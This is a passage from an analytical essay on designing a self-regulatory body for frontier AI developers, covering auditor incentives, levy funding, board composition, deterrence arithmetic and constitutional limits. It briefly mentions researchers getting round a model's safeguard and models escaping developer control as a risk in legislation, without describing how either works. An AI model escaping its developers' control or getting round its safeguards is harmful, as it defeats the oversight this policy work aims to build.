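- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

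Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement cannot have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

Honest audits also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely readings varied between plants. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, for whom the state regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

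SAFA plans to set qualifications for auditors, but Gujarat's experience shows that qualifications can achieve little by themselves. The state already had qualifications, limits on repeat work and the threat of decertification, yet its auditors still filed false reports for the plants that hired them. SAFA would therefore be making a mistake if it qualified auditors and then let each developer choose and pay one. But SAFA cannot learn from the trial which of the four changes to copy, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this evidence is not experimental.

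Parts of the package would be hard to apply to AI developers. Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two competent evaluators can disagree widely about a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. If SAFA paid auditors for agreeing with a back-check, it might reward them for copying the checker's methods. It could still pay bonuses for accuracy on matters of record, such as whether a developer ran a test before the release date.

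Random assignment is also less useful with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, but only a few organizations can evaluate frontier models, and some of them already work closely with particular developers. SAFA could at least choose the auditor itself. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's water and electricity, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report, whereas SAFA's powers are still undefined.

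A small membership makes back-checks easier in one respect, because a body with five members could have someone repeat the most important part of every audit. If it instead back-checked 20% of audits, the rate used in Gujarat, an auditor that carried out three audits a year would have about a 49% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8³).

AI evaluators may also need this kind of discipline less than Gujarat's auditors did. Nobody has shown that they invent results, and METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation. Their more obvious weakness is that they depend on developers for access, which a central fund would not fix. An auditor funded entirely by SAFA could still worry that it would lose access to the next model if it wrote a harsh report.

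### Who should pay

Researchers, not the plants, paid for Gujarat's central fund. If SAFA's members paid into a similar fund, auditors would no longer depend on the companies they audited, but SAFA would still need money from all its members. Any founding member could threaten to withdraw its share of the budget, whereas a broker that left FINRA would lose most of its business.

Thomas would replace membership fees with a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Developers of foreign and open-weight models would contribute whenever someone ran those models on American infrastructure. No single developer would provide enough of the money to have much leverage. The body would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval, and the law would set a minimum and maximum levy as a percentage of computing spending.

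If customers spent $200 billion a year on the computing that the levy covered, a 0.2% rate would raise $400 million. That would pay 200 experts $1 million each and leave $200 million for tests. The levy would also burden a small developer less than a flat fee would, because companies that used less computing would pay less.

The levy is the best of the proposed funding designs, but it would not make the body's funding entirely independent. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell large amounts of computing power, and each of them develops frontier models or owns part of a company that does. Without the statutory minimum, they could try to underfund the body by lobbying for a lower rate. The law would also have to count computing power that a company supplies to itself. Otherwise Google could train a model in its own data centres and pay nothing, while a rival that rented chips would pay the full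 levy.

SAFA cannot tax cloud companies, but it could reduce its founders' leverage by collecting several years' contributions in advance and refusing refunds to members that leave. A founder could then decline to renew, but it could not quickly withdraw money in response to an unwelcome finding. Paying in advance would cost the founders little compared with what they spend on training models, so if they refused, outsiders could reasonably question how independent they wanted SAFA to be.

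### Who should sit on the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. If all 22 vote, the industry governors need two public governors to reach a majority. On a smaller board with five independent governors and four from industry, the industry governors would need only one.

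An independent majority, which Hassabis's plan also includes, therefore protects the public only if the industry governors disagree or nearly all the independent governors oppose them. Rival developers will often disagree about a rule that burdens one more than another. They are more likely to vote together on matters that affect them all similarly, such as how much SAFA publishes or the size of its budget.

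Thomas would have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, who would each need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the winner. Thomas argues that this process would produce independents whom the industry respects. He would prefer people with the temperament of an activist investor to eminent scientists.

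The double approval may work against that aim. A good activist investor makes executives uncomfortable, and the industry governors could reject anyone with a record of doing so. After a few rounds, the nominating committee would learn to put forward only candidates the companies would accept. Thomas's rule does guard against the opposite danger, that the existing independent governors fill the board with their allies. One compromise would let the industry governors reject only a fixed number of candidates for each vacancy, after which the committee's next choice would take the seat.

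There would be no independent governors in place to approve the first ones. Thomas would have the law name them or have them chosen by a committee representing industry, civil society, the supervisor and politics. SAFA has no such law, so its founders would presumably choose the first independent governors, who would then help choose their successors. The founders could avoid much of the suspicion by letting outsiders make the first appointments.

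Thomas also wants members to elect the industry governors instead of giving each company a seat, so that no company can easily push through rules that suit it. This would make little difference to SAFA at first, because an election among three founders for three seats would probably give each founder one. He accepts that each founder may need its own seat for a while, but wants the law to require elections once membership passes a set number.

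In a larger body, the voting method would matter a great deal to newcomers. Suppose ten members elect five governors. If each member casts a vote for every seat, any six that cooperate can win all five, so the three founders and three friendly companies could shut out everyone else. If each member votes for only one candidate, any two members can secure a seat by voting together. The second method would give smaller and open-weight developers a voice if they joined, but it would not help those whom Thomas would exclude from governance, including foreign developers and companies that only deploy open-weight models.

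Wilkins wants people who will never train a frontier model to be represented, and public seats are the only way to do that. But a union leader or consumer advocate may struggle to challenge a developer's account of a technical risk. Unless the board gave such governors their own technical staff, they would end up relying on the industry governors for explanations.

### Staff who move between the body and its members

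Thomas would have people on loan from developers help draft the rules, but not examine members. This sensibly keeps a company's staff out of its own examination, but it still gives them influence over the drafting, when standards can end up matching existing practice. Someone from OpenAI who helps define an adequate test will naturally think of the tests OpenAI runs. The body could reduce this risk by publishing the drafts with the drafters' names and employers, and by inviting outside researchers to propose harder versions.

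His plan lacks the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend. An examiner who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. But a long wait would discourage good applicants and would be hard to enforce in California. The body could instead offer departing examiners a year's pay if they did not join a member during that year. If it had 100 examiners and 20 left each year, the payments at Thomas's benchmark salary would total $20 million, twice CAISI's annual budget. An industry levy could cover this, and if an examiner turned the money down to join a member, her decision would at least indicate how much that member was willing to pay to hire her.

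Limits on staff hired from developers are easier to design. A new examiner could recuse herself from work on her former employer's models for two years and still examine everyone else's. Recusal would have been a milder response to a CAISI director's past job at Anthropic than firing him.

Shares could be a bigger problem than salaries. A former employee who still owned one ten-thousandth of a developer worth $1 trillion would have a stake worth $100 million. A finding that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost her $1 million, a year's pay on Thomas's benchmark. Examiners and governors should have to sell such holdings before they start. Some would refuse the job, particularly if they held shares in a private company that they could not yet sell, but otherwise people would be examining companies in which they had most of their wealth.

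### SAFA's reported candidates

The names reported in September show how hard it would be to find experts without ties to the industry. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists posts for most of them, citing The Information. According to ETV Bharat, the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but not everyone on the list. 李 adds that some of those listed may no longer have been under consideration.

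| Possible post | Person | Relevant ties |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sriram Krishnan | Former venture capitalist; AI adviser to Trump until June |
| Chief executive | Arati Prabhakar | Ran the White House science office under Biden |
| Chair | Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state |
| Chair | David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
| Scientific adviser | Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive of METR, which assesses Anthropic and OpenAI |
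| Scientific adviser | Paul Christiano | Board member of the OpenAI Foundation; adviser to CAISI |

None of these ties suggests that anyone on the list would act improperly, and several would be useful. Krishnan and Prabhakar know how the government works from opposite sides of politics. Barnes runs one of the few organizations that have examined several developers from the inside. For the investors, their holdings in AI companies matter most, and SAFA should publish these if it appoints them.

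The two possible scientific advisers would have more specific conflicts. METR is an obvious candidate to become one of SAFA's qualified auditors, so Barnes would advise the body that decides whether her organization qualifies and who may compete with it. Christiano would have a role at SAFA, at the nonprofit that controls one of its founders, and at the government office with which SAFA still has to divide the testing. He would probably not count as independent under FINRA's definition if he joined SAFA's board, but scientific advisers do not have to meet that definition.

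SAFA could handle both cases with ordinary recusal. Barnes would take no part in decisions about auditors' qualifications, and Christiano would stay out of anything concerning OpenAI. Recusal works for occasional conflicts, but if SAFA has only three members, an adviser who avoids every decision about one of them cannot advise on a large part of its work. SAFA would need other advisers with ties to different companies or to none.

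### Whether a government agency would resist capture better

Thomas responded to the concern about capture in his April article for Lawfare. According to a summary posted as *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, he accepts that the concern is real but argues that it applies to every regulatory scheme, including the present one, in which technology companies already have enormous influence through lobbying that the public cannot see. He argues that under an SRO, companies would have to make the case for their preferred rules openly, and officials and outsiders would also take part in the process.

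This is a good argument for the body Thomas proposes, whose supervisor would have to approve every rule, but a much weaker one for SAFA. Nobody has announced a public process for writing SAFA's standards or a role for outside parties, and nothing would stop its founders from also lobbying the government.

Thomas also replies that the civil service cannot match the pay of a high-quality AI engineer, which he puts at about $1 million a year, and Hoefer points out that private laboratories recruit on market terms. An agency without such people could be captured in another way, because it would have to accept developers' explanations of their own models. This is already a danger at CAISI because its budget is small. Some experts will work for less out of conviction, but a regulator cannot assume that enough will.

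Thomas concedes that Congress could free an ordinary agency from civil service pay rules and fund it through charges on industry. He doubts that it would, because Congress has repeatedly given these advantages to SROs and has never given them all to a direct regulator. But he leaves out a third option, the PCAOB, which Congress created after Enron. It is a private nonprofit that can pay more than the civil service, but the SEC appoints its board, and it gets most of its money from public companies instead of the audit firms it inspects. A similar body for AI could hire the experts Thomas wants without giving developers any seats on its board.

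## Penalties and the government agency behind them

Even a self-regulatory body that its members could not capture might publish a member's breach without changing that member's behavior. A developer may accept bad publicity if it expects a delayed launch to hurt it more. The body would then need a stronger penalty, backed by either the developer's prior consent or a law.

### What a private body could impose

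The table runs from the mildest penalty to the most severe. It assumes a body like SAFA, which would have members but no statute.

| Penalty | Could SAFA impose it? | Legal footing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private finding | Yes | Membership contract | The member can ignore it |
| Published finding | Yes | A contract that permits publication | Confidentiality terms, and a defamation suit if the finding is false |
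| Extra testing | Yes, if the member agreed in advance | Membership contract | The member can resign |
| Fine | Up to a point | Membership contract, ideally with money paid in advance | Courts may not enforce a sum far above the harm |
| Suspension of a model in use | Only if the member cooperates | Membership contract | Antitrust risk, and courts prefer to award money |
| Blocked release | Only if the member cooperates | Membership contract | The same |

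If a member refused to accept a penalty, SAFA would have to sue. American courts usually award money for a broken contract, and they are reluctant to enforce an agreed sum that greatly exceeds the harm the other side could have expected. SAFA would struggle to show that it had lost hundreds of millions of dollars because a member skipped a test.

The organization could enforce penalties more easily if it already held the money. Each member might pay a large deposit on joining and forfeit part of it after a breach. A court could still find the forfeited sum excessive, but the member would have to sue and explain publicly why it wanted the money back.

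### How large a penalty would have to be

A developer that cares only about money will keep a promise when:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer skips a promised test to release a model a month early. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. This figure is uncertain and used here only as an illustration. If the early release brings in an extra tenth of a month's revenue, the developer gains about $580 million. With a 30% chance of a penalty, the penalty has to exceed about $1.9 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh that gain.

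| Fine | Amount | Share of the $1.9 billion needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, maximum for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher; $2.1 billion on the figure above | 108% |
| FINRA's largest fine, against the broker Robinhood in 2021 | $57 million | 3% |
| New York's RAISE Act, maximum | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2% |
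| California's SB 53, maximum | $1 million per violation | 0.05% |

Only the EU maximum is high enough, and only barely. The gain and the EU cap are both proportional to revenue here, so the result doesn't depend on the uncertain $70 billion figure. A fine of 3% of a year's revenue deters this breach only if the chance of a penalty is above about 28% (0.1 / 12 / 0.03). In the earlier five-step illustration, the body disclosed about 25% of breaches, which would be too few.

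The Act also bases the cap on revenue from the previous financial year. For a developer whose revenue had tripled since then, the cap would be about $0.7 billion, and the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 83%. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the developer far more than the fine.

A fine with a fixed cap is a weaker deterrent for a larger company. Under SB 53, a court would have to find nearly 2,000 separate violations before the fines exceeded the gain from one early release. Robinhood's fine looks small next to these sums, but it was about 6% of its parent company's revenue for the previous year, twice the EU's percentage. FINRA can hurt a medium-sized broker with a fine of that size, but a regulator would have to fine OpenAI about $4 billion to hurt it as much.

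Few regulators would do that over a missed test, and a body that depended on OpenAI for a third of its budget would be even less likely to. Delay is a more practical penalty. If a month's head start is worth $580 million, two weeks of extra testing costs a developer about $270 million, more than four times FINRA's record fine, and the examiners do not have to collect any money. A suspension also works by delaying the developer. If the chance of a penalty is 0.3 and each month is worth the same, the suspension has to last more than 3.3 months (1 / 0.3) to outweigh a one-month head start.

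Catching the breach before release also reduces the additional penalty needed, because the developer never gets the benefit of releasing early. If every detected breach is found in time to stop the early release, that penalty falls from $1.9 billion to about $1.4 billion.

Much smaller penalties are enough to deter breaches that are easy to prove and bring little benefit. If publishing a safety report late saves a developer $5 million and examiners notice 90% of late reports, a $6 million fine is enough. SAFA could collect that from a deposit.

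A published finding might also deter a developer more than any fine SAFA could enforce. To deter the early release, it would have to cost the developer about 2.8% of a year's revenue in lost business. That is possible if banks and government departments read SAFA's reports and switch suppliers, as some clients did after critical reviews of their accountants. But customers may stop checking developers themselves once a body does it for them. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that a self-regulatory body's investigations can crowd out reputational penalties, which harms the people the investigations are supposed to protect.

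### Why the threat of government enforcement matters

In an earlier paper, *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), the same three economists, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, concluded that an industry body acting alone chooses to enforce its rules laxly. If the government threatens to enforce the rules itself, the body enforces them just strictly enough to keep the government out.

The model concerns investment fraud. A customer gives money to a broker, and only the broker sees whether the investment did well or badly. Suppose a good result returns 200 and a bad one 100. A dishonest broker can report a good result as bad and keep the difference of 100. Customers can discourage this by promising brokers a large share of any good result they report, and the self-regulatory body can do so by investigating some of the brokers who report bad results and taking everything from those who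 lied.

The more the body investigates, the less customers have to leave brokers to keep them honest. If it investigates 10% of bad reports, a liar can expect to keep 90, so customers have to leave an honest broker at least 90. If it investigates 60%, they have to leave only 40. (These numbers ignore the brokers' dislike of risk, which the model includes.) A body that works for brokers will investigate very little, because its members earn more when customers have to pay them more to be honest. This can happen without corruption in the body or fraud by its members.

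Now suppose the government would choose 60% and can investigate brokers itself, though at a higher cost than the body. If the body investigates 10%, the government investigates another 50%. Brokers still end up with 40, and they also bear part of the cost of the government's investigations. The body therefore does better to investigate the full 60% itself. The government never has to act as long as everyone believes it would. Van Koten and Ortmann (2016), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested the model in a laboratory with people playing the roles, and the results broadly supported it.

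The good outcome in the 2005 model depends on the government seeing how strict the body really is before deciding what to do. In a later paper, van Koten (2018), *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, the body can announce one level of enforcement and carry out another, and the government learns the truth only afterwards. The body then has no reason to do the work it announced, so in equilibrium it investigates nobody and the government has to do everything at the higher cost. Van Koten's experiments also supported this prediction. He proposes a fairly light remedy, in which someone checks that the body does what it announced and punishes it if it does not.

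SAFA would be closer to the second model. It could announce quarterly audits of every member, but the public and the government would see little of the auditors' work. A supervisor with the right to read the auditors' files would put the government back in the position it has in the 2005 model.

Other assumptions fit AI less well. In the model, an investigation always establishes whether the broker lied, but two competent examiners can disagree about whether an AI system has crossed a threshold. The government in the model wants what customers want, but a real one may care more about staying ahead of China. The victims of an AI accident may also be people who never bought anything from the developer, so they cannot protect themselves by offering it a better contract.

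The government must also be able to investigate. When investigations are very expensive, it chooses to carry out few of them, and the self-regulatory organization only has to match that low level. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million a year, poses only a small threat. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that brokers start with no wealth, which limits the penalties they can pay. The largest AI developers could pay a fine of billions of dollars.

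### What a supervisor would do

In Thomas's design, a supervisor would approve or reject the body's rules, approve its budget and hear appeals from developers that the body's board had ruled against. It could also enforce the rules against developers directly and punish the body for failing to enforce them.

The SEC has used this last power, which nobody would have over SAFA. In 1996 it censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police dealers who had coordinated their price quotes. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

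Supervisors differ in how much control they have over the rules of the bodies they supervise. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body responsible for grid reliability to propose a standard on a particular subject, but Thomas says it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can add to, change or delete the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would combine these powers, so that the supervisor could set a deadline for a rule and write its own if the body failed to respond properly. To stop a politically motivated supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit the subjects it could address, require it to give reasons and let the courts review disputes.

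He would also have the body order extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor. This fits the deterrence calculation well, because the body can easily order extra tests that are burdensome for the developer.

| | SEC | Agency built from CAISI | New independent agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of supervising an industry body | Decades | None | None |
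| Knowledge of AI models | Little | The best available in government, but a small staff | It would have to hire |
| Work for Congress | Give the SEC powers over AI | Give CAISI regulatory powers and separate it from the standards institute | Create the whole agency |
| Main danger | It cannot judge cyber or biological risks | The Commerce Department traditionally promotes industry | Years without a working supervisor |

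Thomas prefers the middle option, which would be built around CAISI's work on testing models before release and coordinating with other agencies, and would leave standards research where it is. This seems right, because a supervisor that cannot interpret test results would have to accept the industry body's explanation of them. The SEC's experience is easier to acquire than that technical ability, since Congress could copy the relevant parts of securities law and the supervisor could hire some of the people who apply them.

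The Cato Institute proposes several private evaluators instead of a single body, each under an agency that already knows the field. One for cybersecurity could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. Competition might produce better tests, though Cato admits that developers could shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

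Many promises span several fields, which is the greater problem for verification. If a developer lets staff use a model before its safeguards are ready, the breach may concern biology, hacking and loss of control at once. Three evaluators could each assume that another was investigating, unless the law made one of them responsible for the developer as a whole.

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared with members of Congress, would keep private bodies from imposing the heaviest penalty, blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would leave over 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or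 do damage worth upwards of $1 billion.

Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from an arbitrary ban. But the legal standard is whether a model is dangerous, so a broken promise would not be enough. If a developer had skipped its biological tests, the department might lack the evidence to prove that the model was dangerous. The bill partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators to review developers regularly and report imminent risks within 72 hours. It would work better if a judge could also halt a release until the developer had completed a promised test.

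### Constitutional limits on private enforcement

American law limits how much of this power Congress could give to a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organization may exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a public agency. The leading cases concern horse racing, and courts disagree about how closely the agency has to supervise the private organization.

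In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and racetrack safety, and had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversee it. At first the FTC could not reject a rule on policy grounds. After the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals found this unconstitutional, Congress let the FTC change the rules as it saw fit, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules.

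That saved the rulemaking, but in June 2026 Duncan (2026), writing for the same court in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, held that the Authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional. The Authority could open investigations, issue subpoenas, search premises, levy fines and sue without the FTC's approval. The FTC could review a fine afterwards, but Duncan thought that was too late. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, and has the police review the fines. Everyone would still say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law, and if a driver settled for a smaller fine, the police might never look at the case.

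The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the opposite conclusion six months earlier. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). Unless the Supreme Court settles the matter, a compulsory AI body could be lawful in Ohio but unlawful in Texas, where SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, has its headquarters.

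FINRA has lost on a narrower point. In November 2024, the appeals court in Washington barred it from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) notes that the judges were unanimous on this but split on FINRA's wider authority. Blocking a developer's main model would harm the developer at least as much as expulsion harms a broker, so an AI body would probably have to wait for its supervisor too. During the wait, a dangerous model might stay in use or a harmless one might go out of date. Cato suggests fixed deadlines for the review, with temporary safeguards while a developer appeals.

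The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, thinks no amount of review would be enough. Its paper *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that people who enforce federal law must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires, which for senior officials means nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. Nobody at FINRA has been appointed that way. The group has made the same argument to the appeals court in Washington in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur* (Andrews and Morgan, 2026), which supports a man challenging an SEC order in a FINRA case.

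Duncan rejected this argument for the horse-racing body because he considered it a private organization, to which the clause does not apply. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* replies that whether the clause applies depends on the power a body holds, whatever its label, since the government could otherwise escape any constitutional limit by setting up a company. If the courts came to agree, Thomas's board could not enforce federal law, because the industry and the sitting governors would choose its members. A body modelled on the PCAOB would be safer, because the Supreme Court accepted the SEC's appointment of the PCAOB's board in 2010.

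According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority, because the government has little expertise and moves slowly. But he considers the argument incomplete, because self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

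None of this threatens SAFA as planned, because a body that acts only by contract exercises no government power and so needs no supervisor or presidential appointments. But it can do little to an unwilling member beyond publishing its findings. If Congress gave it the power to compel evidence and stop a release, it would need a supervisor, which would bring back some of the delay self-regulation was meant to avoid.

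Cato argues from the history of securities regulation that relying on self-regulation, with the government in reserve, leads to greater government power. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation then fell short often enough that Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. Cato would therefore leave research, standards, testing and audits to private bodies from the start, and reserve compulsion and punishment for the government.

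The dilemma should be less severe for AI than it was for brokers, because there are so few developers. FINRA carries out thousands of examinations and investigations a year, and the SEC could not approve each one in advance without duplicating FINRA's work. If an AI body with five members opened ten investigations into each of them a year, its supervisor would have to approve about one a week. The supervisor could also approve every subpoena and every serious penalty. This would take little time and answer most of Duncan's objections, provided the supervisor had staff who understood the requests.

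### Whether Washington is a credible threat

SAFA's founders might still enforce their rules strictly if they feared what the government would do otherwise. The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that the government can act quickly. Claims Journal describes them as blocking foreign nationals from using the models. An export control can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to shut off everyone, as Anthropic did. The government thus took a leading product off the market without a new law, a hearing or a finding that the company had broken a promise.

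The last of these omissions weakens the threat as a reason to comply. A strict industry body is useful to its members only if strictness makes intervention less likely:

(chance of intervention if the body is lax − chance if it is strict) × cost of intervention > cost of being strict

If an intervention would cost the members $5 billion and strict enforcement would cost them $200 million, strict enforcement saves them money on average only if it reduces the chance of intervention by more than four percentage points. If officials react mainly to alarming demonstrations, as they did when Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguard, strict enforcement might reduce the chance only from 30% to 28%. The members would then spend $200 million to save an average of $100 million.

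The government could strengthen the incentive without intervening more often by saying in advance that it would leave developers alone on matters where SAFA had published credible audits and step in where SAFA had not. It has not said anything that definite.

The administration's other actions suggest that it would rather not step in. The draft order for a joint regulator stalled, and nobody can enforce the accord that followed. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. Competition with China makes intervention harder to justify. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks attributed this to America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

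Developers cannot rely on this reluctance, and the uncertainty deters them somewhat. A company may pay for protection against even a small chance of a repeat of the Fable 5 shutdown. But it will mainly want to avoid embarrassing demonstrations, and skipping an internal test is unlikely to lead to one.

Existing law offers a more specific threat. The FTC can treat a false public claim as a deceptive business practice, so a developer that advertised its compliance with SAFA's standards while breaking them could face a case. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. The SEC could act against a developer that misled investors about safety, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been considering stock market listings. SAFA could make these cases easier to bring by requiring each member to publish,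 at fixed intervals, a statement signed by someone at the company that it had complied, which a federal agency could then test.

### Political control of the supervisor

Both agencies now answer more directly to the president. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from removal at will. The president can now remove most of them at will. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive". DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that the court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a case decided the same day.

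Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer the SEC to the Commerce Department. In his design, independence would come from the industry body's own board, whose members the president could not remove. This is an advantage over an ordinary agency, but the constitutional cases limit it. To satisfy Duncan, the supervisor would have to control investigations and penalties as well as rules. A president who could dismiss the supervisor could then stop an investigation of a friendly developer, or encourage an investigation of a critic, without removing any board members.

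Both dangers are plausible in an industry whose leaders visit the White House and take opposing sides in political disputes. The administration may have acted toward Anthropic entirely for security reasons, but neither a developer in dispute with the government nor its competitors could be sure of that.

Congress could make interference harder to hide by requiring the supervisor to publish its reasons whenever it refused an investigation or reduced a penalty, and by letting a court review those reasons. It could also let the industry body publish its findings before the supervisor decided on a punishment. Customers, insurers and state officials would then know about the breach even if a president spared the developer a fine.

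### California as an alternative

State officials do not depend on the president, and California has gone further than the federal government. It has enacted SB 813, on independent verification, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would go well beyond these laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

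A shutdown order would be a far stronger penalty than SB 53's $1 million fines, and several of the largest developers could hardly avoid it by moving a few offices. For now it is only a recommendation. The legislature would have to pass it, and Newsom leaves office in January. Congress could also override California. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting, so a federal threat that applied only to the most extreme dangers might replace California's uncertain one.
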